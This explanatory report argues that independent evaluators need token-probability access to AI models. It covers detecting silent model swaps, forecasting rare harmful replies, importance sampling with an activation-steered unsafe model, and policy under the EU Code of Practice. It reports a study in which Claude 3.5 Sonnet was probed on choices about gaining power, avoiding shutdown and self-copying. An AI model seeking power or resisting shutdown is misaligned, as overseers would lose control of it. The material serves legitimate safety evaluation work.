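Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. No provider confirmed any of them. Two providers declined to give details and two did not reply. A hardware or software change could produce the same signal as a model change, so the count doesn't show how often providers swapped or retrained a model.

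### A text-only method that nearly matches it

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes almost as well without logprobs as with them. They use border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are practically tied as the most likely reply.

Suppose "The" and "I" are exactly tied, so each appears half the time at any temperature above zero. The provider then fine-tunes the model slightly, and "The" gains a logit margin of 0.05. At T = 1, its probability rises only to 0.512, and an evaluator would need about 6,100 replies for the 95% margin of error to be as small as that shift. At T = 0.01, the sampler divides the margin by 0.01, making it 5, and "The" appears 99.3% of the time. The evaluator would then usually see no "I" in ten replies.

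At low temperature, a prompt with one clearly most likely next token can't reveal a small change to the model, because the model outputs the same token before and after the change. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the ratio of the change's signal to the sampling noise grows without limit if the top tokens are tied, and falls to zero if one token leads.

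Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but limited numerical precision and fluctuations between calls make them common in practice. To find them, the researchers sent each single-token prompt three times at a temperature of 0 and kept the prompts that got more than one answer. They then monitored five of these border inputs with three calls each. On altered open-weight models, this method reached an AUROC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, assuming hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The next-best text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67.

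The method also worked on live services, where it detected eight lasting changes among 53 endpoints over 23 days. One matched the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company that had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

Border inputs are strong evidence that detecting small changes doesn't require logprobs, but they only work when the temperature is near zero and the first token is visible. Researchers found them on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. Two of the failures were endpoints that hid the reasoning trace, which contained the first token the model wrote. The search also left out expensive endpoints, so the 78% is weak evidence about the strongest models, although an earlier search found border inputs on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

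Border inputs are less suited to the newest closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which either fix the temperature or return logprobs whenever users can lower it. Border inputs are most useful for open-weight models on services that return only text, where they replace most of what logprobs offered for this purpose.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to count

With token probabilities, an evaluator can measure the chance of a one-in-a-million answer in a single call, instead of sampling millions of replies and counting how often it appears. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this advantage in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict how a model will behave on many more prompts than anyone has tested.

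"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows a certain behaviour, and examines how the highest values grow with the number of prompts. It finds that −ln Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n is multiplied by ten, where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.000001, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.0001. The negative natural logs of these probabilities are 13.8 and 9.2, and the second is two-thirds of the first. Applying the same ratio twice more gives 6.1 and then 4.1, so an evaluator would forecast that one prompt in 10,000 will exceed a probability of 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will exceed 1.7%. An evaluator who only sent each of the first 1,000 prompts once would probably not have seen the behavior.

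The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time.

In another experiment, which is closer to a test of preference, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts. The elicitation probability was the probability of choosing the misaligned option. Forecasts of its maximum were off by 0.05 on average. As with other forced choices, the answers may not match what the model would do in an open-ended task.

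Most of these experiments used logprobs. Reading the probability of one fixed harmful sentence takes a single pass through the model, but misses other sentences with the same meaning. To include these, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts. They switched to a smaller experiment because of the cost. The forecasts were still right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5.

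An outside evaluator can use the method with text alone, but needs at least 100 times as many calls. If a prompt's elicitation probability is 0.0001, there is a 99% chance that none of 100 replies will show the behavior, and the evaluator couldn't tell the prompt from one with a probability of zero. This matters less for the forecast because the method uses only the ten riskiest prompts, and an evaluator can stop sampling the others early.

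### Estimating rare replies with an unsafe copy

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to one prompt. They use importance sampling, which draws replies from a second model that misbehaves more often and then corrects for the difference:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

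The sum runs over k replies from the unsafe model. For each reply x, h(x) is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is its probability under the original model, and q(x) is its probability under the unsafe model.

For example, suppose 250 of 500 replies from the unsafe model are harmful, and each was 5,000 times more likely under that model than under the original. Each harmful reply then counts as 1/5,000, and the estimated rate for the original is 250 / 5,000 / 500 = 0.0001.

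The researchers made the unsafe model by adding a vector to the original's internal activations, which requires access to the original's weights. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They also found that small changes in wording could greatly change the estimated chance of a harmful answer. It was about one in a million when they asked Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and 19% for one paraphrase of that request.

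In this study, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once at the lowest temperature, but plain sampling produced at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them in 10,000 tries per request. Such figures are very sensitive to mistakes by the model that judges the replies. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would report a harmful reply for 63% of requests that never produced one. The study used the same judge for Olmo 3 7B and found harmful replies to only 17.9% of the requests, which suggests that the judge's error rate was lower than one in 10,000.

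If an evaluator used an unrelated open-weight model as the unsafe model, the only missing number would be p(x), the closed model's probability of a reply it did not write. An API that scored user-supplied text would provide p(x). The estimate could still be poor if the open model favoured different harmful replies from the closed model.

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to avoid this problem even with full access. The researchers drew a billion replies from Qwen3.5-0.8B and chose 21 cases of behaviour such as swearing or switching language, with probabilities from 0.00001 to 0.1. They then tested ways to produce more examples that resembled the genuine ones. Special system prompts needed little computation, but using more did not make their examples resemble the real ones. Fine-tuning on genuine examples produced similar ones only after about a million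 runs of the model, by which point plain sampling would have produced about ten examples of even the rarest behaviour. Logprobs would therefore greatly reduce the computation needed for some rare-event estimates, but would not make them reliable in every case.

### Methods that need more than logprobs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a related problem in which the prompt varies and the model always picks its most likely token. They ask how often a random prompt would make it pick a certain unlikely token. They tested four methods:

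- **Independent token changes.** Gradients show which input tokens raise the target token's logit. The method samples prompts with more of those tokens and corrects for it, as in importance sampling.
- **A guided random walk.** This changes one input token at a time, also using gradients, and can find combinations of tokens that matter together.
- **Recombined activations.** The method records the model's final activations on many prompts and splits each into two parts. Pairing parts from different prompts turns 1,000 recordings into a million artificial ones.
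- **A fitted curve.** This measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest one, then uses a normal distribution to estimate how often the gap would close.

The models had one, two or four layers, and the true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton found these probabilities from about 4.3 billion runs per model and type of prompt. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of the tokens. The two gradient methods did best, followed by recombined activations. Guessing the same number every time stood in for plain sampling, and the fitted curve did barely better.

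Only that last method works from logits alone, and it needs the logit of a token that would rarely be among the top 20. Restoring ordinary logprobs would therefore not let outsiders use the better methods, which require weights or activations.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out that Wu and Hilton's comparison also helped every method by adjusting the estimates with the true probabilities, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. It proposes breaking a rare event into likelier steps, much as a one-in-a-million event can be a chain of six one-in-ten events. In the one-layer and four-layer models, this approach beat recombined activations when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. Recombining activations did better when underestimates counted more, because it tends to overestimate.

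The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which carried out Wu and Hilton's study, wants to use such methods on behaviour so harmful that it must never occur after release. ARC notes that a filter could easily block a single dangerous token, but the behaviour people worry about involves long replies or actions. Nobody has shown that these methods work for such behaviour in a large model.

### Scoring text the model didn't write

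Tests for memorised benchmark data also need the probability of supplied text. The questions in a benchmark usually have an arbitrary order, so a model that has never seen the file should assign about the same probability to the published order as to a shuffled one. If it assigns a clearly higher probability to the published order, it was probably trained on the file. OpenAI's echo option once made such tests possible through an API.

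With only text, the evaluator would have to estimate the probability one token at a time. At 100 calls per token, a 50-token question would take 5,000 calls. The API would also have to let the user write the start of the reply, which Claude Fable 5.2 does not allow.

Evaluators can have to do much more work without token probabilities. When Kuditipudi and colleagues tested whether one model derives from another, they drew up to 48 million samples to imitate a text-only API. With token probabilities, three million scoring passes would have been enough.

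### What evaluators could ask for

Most of these evaluations need much less than a full list of logits. The table gives the smallest useful request for each.

| Purpose | Smallest useful access | What the developer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a silent change | Top few logprobs for a few short prompts | A few numbers about the same prompts each time |
| Measure a choice between two labels | Both label probabilities | Two numbers per call |
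| Estimate a rare reply or test for memorised text | One total logprob for supplied text | One number per text |
| Estimate rare behaviour across many prompts | Gradients or activations, or a test run by the developer | The model's internals, unless the developer runs the test |

Logprob tracking needs only one call an hour, or 8,760 a year, so a provider could limit calls to that rate without disrupting it. Repeating one prompt also reveals little to someone trying to steal the model, because it produces nearly the same logits every time, and the attack that recovered a model's last layer needed logits from thousands of different prompts. But a provider that knew the prompt could store the old logprobs and keep returning them after changing the model, so evaluators should choose their own prompts and keep them private.

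Seemingly minor API rules can also raise the cost. In September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that OpenAI had begun requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter. If the model used all 16, hourly tracking would still be cheap, but it would cost about $1.70 a year instead of $0.14.

A provider could round logprobs to the nearest 0.1. Each value would then be off by at most 0.05, and the difference between two values by at most 0.1. For a hidden probability of 0.8, the evaluator would get an estimate between 0.78 and 0.82, about as precise as counting 1,000 replies. Rounding would hide some small changes to a model, though averaging over repeated calls, whose values fluctuate naturally, would recover part of the lost detail. An attacker could also average over many calls, so rounding works best with a rate limit.

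A provider that gives vetted evaluators access to token probabilities can use a contract to limit who sees the data and what they do with it. Concern about distillation is a weak reason to withhold a few thousand label probabilities, but a stronger reason to withhold full logits or the logprobs of a hidden reasoning trace.

For a model that always reasons, logprobs on the final label would add little to a preference study, because the evaluator would still have to sample many reasoning traces and count the answers. Giving evaluators repeated replies for free or at a discount would help more, and would reveal nothing that a paying customer can't already see.

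The developer could run the evaluator's prompts internally and report the probabilities. This suits methods that need activations or an unsafe copy of the model, which a developer may never let outsiders handle. The evaluator has to trust the results, but could partly check them by choosing 20 of the prompts at random after the developer has reported, sampling 100 replies to each from the public API, and comparing how often each reply appears with its reported probability. This would expose large errors if the developer used the same model and settings as the public API, but it couldn't verify the probabilities of rare replies, for which internal access matters most.

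### Rules on evaluator access

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires companies that sign it to have independent external evaluators test their models. A company is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, including by requesting access to models.

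Requiring outside evaluation doesn't by itself give evaluators access to token probabilities. An evaluator who sees only the text produced after hidden reasoning would face the same limits as any customer, except for having a larger budget. The terms of access therefore matter as much as the evaluator's independence.

The "similarly safe" exemption depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. Chauvin and colleagues' results suggest that two models can have similar scores even when their logprobs clearly differ. An evaluator who saw such a difference would know that earlier measurements of the model's preferences may no longer apply, though the difference wouldn't show that the newer model is less safe.

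Proposals for wider access may also ask for too much at once if they group logprobs with activations and fine-tuning, as Charnock and colleagues do. A developer could have good reasons to refuse fine-tuning, which lets a user alter the model, but could still safely return two label probabilities. If evaluators requested each kind of access separately, a developer would find it harder to cite the risks of one as a reason to refuse another.
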